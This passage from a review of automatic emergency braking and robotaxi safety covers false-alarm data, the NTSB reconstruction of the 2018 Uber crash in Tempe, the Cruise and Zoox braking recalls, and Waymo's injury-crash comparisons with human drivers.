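Publicity also changes the number of complaints. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), which opened the CR-V and Accord investigation, lists 278 complaints about 1.7 million cars. By April 2024, the number of complaints had more than quadrupled, while the number of cars under investigation had less than doubled. Two more years of driving explain part of the increase, but news of the investigation probably also prompted owners to report braking they had ignored.

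Few studies measure false alarms directly, and those are small. Lenard and colleagues cite a European naturalistic driving study in which a forward collision warning system flagged 36 incidents with cyclists. Reviewers found that only three were genuine near-crashes. Some of the other 33 warnings may still have been useful, and a false-alarm rate can't be calculated without the distance driven.

Manufacturers are best placed to know how often false alarms happen, since their cars' software decides when to brake. But NHTSA's files on the Insight, Passport and Atlas mark the number of manufacturers' field reports as confidential. Companies have shown through PARTS that they will share sensitive data if an independent body holds it. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* says that PARTS now uses mileage and data transmitted from vehicles, although the results it lists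 concern crashes prevented. If those data also included every AEB activation, with a few seconds of video, researchers could calculate a false-alarm rate and distinguish alarms caused by people who stopped at the kerb from alarms for objects that were never there.

Crash records do not capture every missed intervention. In some of the conflicts in Zhao's recordings, the car could not have braked hard enough, and the cyclist prevented the collision by stopping or swerving. If a car with AEB fails to brake in time but the cyclist gets out of the way, there is no crash for the police to record.

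Comparisons between cars with and without AEB will also become harder. By 2026, carmakers had met a voluntary commitment to fit AEB to nearly all new American vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Cicchino could compare identical models because some buyers had not paid for the option. Now that few new cars lack AEB, researchers will have to compare better systems with worse ones, which requires knowing what each system did before the crash.

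## Investigated failures of automated vehicles

Automated vehicles record what their software detects, predicts and does, so investigators can often trace errors that a complaint about an ordinary car would not explain. The best documented case is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

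### The Tempe crash

Shortly before 10 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 72 km/h. Uber had fitted the car with lidar, radar, cameras and experimental software that did all the driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

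Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was already on the road and the car was about 107 metres away. The software then changed its mind about her repeatedly:

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
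| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its track, or earlier positions, and a goal that depended on its class. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

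Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her track, including her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build a new track, it predicted that she would travel along the road like a car or a cyclist. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

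The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, though doing so might have helped. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The lane widths and positions that the NTSB gives imply that Herzberg covered about 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, a brisk and fairly steady 1.6 m/s. With an unbroken track, even a constant-velocity predictor should have forecast the collision several seconds ahead. Vinkestijn and You cite the crash as a reason to predict crossings two to four seconds in advance. However, it is weak support for reading intention from head turns and other cues, because Herzberg had already begun to cross and the software only needed to retain her previous positions.

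### The one-second delay

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected Herzberg partly in the car's lane. It still treated her as stationary, so it planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

Between those two moments, it became too late for the car to stop before the point of impact. Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 9 m/s² on that road. With the 0.2-second brake delay assumed earlier, it needed about 25 metres to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, it was roughly 28 metres from the point of impact 1.5 seconds before the collision and 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds.

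Hard braking could still have made the impact much less severe, but Uber had programmed the software to delay braking in an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In such cases, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told NTSB that it had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

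If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the software braked hard only when it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if braking hard would have softened the impact. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

A rough calculation separates the effect of the delay from that of the limits:

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
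|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | 55 to 60 km/h |
| Immediate braking as hard as the road allowed | Less than 25 km/h |

Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because at the permitted rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. More time was lost in the four seconds before the emergency, when the software had detected Herzberg but kept predicting the wrong path.

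### Why the safeguard failed

Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while the software was driving. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

A short delay, like the one in Betschinske and Peters' simple AEB, can filter out false alarms harmlessly if it ends before the braking deadline. Uber's delay began only when avoiding the collision already required more braking than the software would apply. Over the next second, the required braking would increase unless the hazard moved away or had been misdetected. In a real emergency, the software would therefore usually still be unable to avoid the collision within its limits when the delay ended, and it would then not brake hard at all.

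Uber's software delayed braking to guard against false alarms, and this caused a missed intervention. The delay applied whether a prediction was correct or incorrect, because it did not help the software tell the two apart. Uber relied on the operator to respond when a prediction was correct.

The driver was watching television on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the drive, including from about six seconds to one second before the impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time.

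### What the Board blamed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which may have resulted from drugs impairing her judgement.

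The Volvo's own forward collision warning and AEB were also inactive, because they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

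Uber changed most of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, let braking force build up four times as fast and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of an impact. Volvo's AEB stayed on, and each car carried two operators. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

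Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but it was then testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² can start braking as late as about one second before impact, compared with 1.6 seconds at 72 km/h. Predictions are easier over the shorter period, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

### Braking for people behind or alongside

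More recent investigations show the opposite failure, in which an automated taxi (robotaxi) brakes hard unnecessarily and someone runs into it. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three reports that its cars had braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind. Each car had a safety driver on board and was rear-ended.

In August 2024, Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 cars in its fleet. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists several errors that could cause unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up behind. The software could mispredict the path of that vehicle or cyclist, its sensors could become less precise at such close range, or it could react wrongly to something ahead. Cruise updated the software for perception, prediction and planning, but did not publish how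 many of the braking events each error had caused.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, had two similar crashes within five days in April 2024. In the first, the Las Vegas crash mentioned earlier, its test vehicle braked for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was apparently trying to overtake. In the second, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes quickly approached the vehicle from behind and moved from its left side to its right. Zoox reported that the software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

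NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, attributes four collisions partly to Zoox's vehicles. All four involved a pedestrian, a rider or another unprotected road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox argued that neither fault was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was small, but it recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025. It had already updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis that November. Zoox reported no repeat of either fault after April 2024. That is encouraging, but with so few vehicles and such rare situations, it doesn't prove that the update worked.

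If a false alarm makes a car brake for someone behind it, the braking can cause the collision that the software predicted. Suppose a robotaxi and a cyclist five metres behind it are both travelling at 20 km/h. The software wrongly predicts a collision and brakes at 6 m/s². If the cyclist takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², they hit the stationary car at about 16 km/h. If the robotaxi had kept its speed, the gap would have stayed the same. A collision check that covers all directions therefore needs to assess whether braking would help, as well as whether a collision is likely.

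### Riders and walkers in robotaxis' paths

As in the Tempe crash, an automated vehicle lost track of a person in San Francisco on 8 May 2025, though in a different way. An e-scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, whose injuries from the collision were minor. The incident led to the recall mentioned earlier, over the failure to keep detecting a person lying next to the vehicle. Zoox paused its driverless service and installed new software on 21 May, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) does not describe how the software changed.

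The fallen rider's intention did not matter, because a vehicle should not set off with anyone lying beside it. A collision with an e-bike that Zoox (2025) reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles is much more relevant to predicting what a cyclist will do. The rider waited in the bike lane to the right of a robotaxi at a red light, then set off straight ahead before the light turned green. When the robotaxi was nearly through the junction, the rider suddenly turned left and accelerated across its path. The robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid contact.

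Zoox says its vehicle braked appropriately and could not have avoided the contact. That may well be right, because a rider going straight gives little warning of a sudden turn. But the account is Zoox's own, and it omits the distance between the vehicle and the rider and the path the software had predicted. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the prediction was poor or whether a wider gap would have left time to stop.

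The same difficulty arises with cars. The Zoox recall mentioned earlier concerned vehicles that approach slowly from the side, such as those edging out of driveways, and then stop, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Ads software error may cause crash* (2025). These vehicles closely resemble the cyclist who rides up to the kerb and waits, but the likely result here was a collision rather than needless braking.

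Some investigations end without identifying a cause. In October 2023, after two reports of crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians (ABC News, *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis*). That month, a Cruise car hit, dragged and seriously injured a pedestrian. The agency closed the case without taking action after General Motors decided to shut down the business (Transport Topics, *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis*).

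Waymo, which runs a far larger service, has also recalled its software, though the recent recalls concern road rules and closures rather than misread cyclists. One of them suggests that a software update may not fix the problem. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they had failed to stop for school buses, around which children often cross. In November 2026, after reports of further violations, NHTSA began to examine whether that recall had worked (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

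### How often people get hurt

Case reports like these can show how a failure happens, but not how often. Investigators start from crashes, so they rarely examine encounters in which the same software worked, or braked needlessly with no vehicle behind to hit the car. The Cruise investigation came closest to a fuller count. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) covers 7,632 occasions when Cruise's software braked hard, and finds that Cruise's cars contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user.

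There was about one crash for every 760 hard brakings. This ratio is not a false-alarm rate, because NHTSA selected the events by measures such as deceleration, without judging whether the braking was appropriate. Some of the braking may have saved lives. The summary also omits the distance driven. Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but the recall report contains no figures to support this.

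Injury rates are better documented. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its injury crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance there:

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
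|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer |

Waymo's vehicles had one injury crash with a pedestrian every 39 million miles and one with a cyclist every 30 million. The counts are small, so chance could have affected these rates. If the expected numbers of crashes are exact, the true reduction could be from about 84 to 97 per cent for pedestrians and 74 to 94 per cent for cyclists. An earlier Waymo analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, found reductions of 92 and 82 per cent, so the reductions have persisted as the distance has grown almost fivefold.

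The expected numbers come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. It also raises them because it assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, a national estimate that may be wrong for these cities. Without that correction, the reductions would still be about 89 per cent for pedestrians and 80 per cent for cyclists.

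Waymo computed these results itself and stands to benefit from them, although it uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA and publishes the data for others to check. An independent IIHS comparison, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles. Those rates cover crashes in general, so they do not confirm the much larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists.

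Low injury rates do not show that the software reads intentions well, because a vehicle that always slows near people may hurt very few of them while often misjudging what they mean to do. Waymo's comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so it would leave out a cyclist who falls while avoiding a robotaxi that has braked suddenly.

The front-to-rear crashes provide an indirect check on needless braking. In such a crash between two cars, an average car should be the one in front about half the time, or in about 85 of the 169 expected crashes. If Waymo's vehicles hardly ever run into the car ahead, then other drivers hit them from behind in nearly all of their 88 crashes, which is close to the average. On that assumption, needless braking is not causing a large excess of injuries. However, a smooth, predictable vehicle might get hit less often than average,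 and these totals can't show whether some needless braking has cancelled out that advantage.
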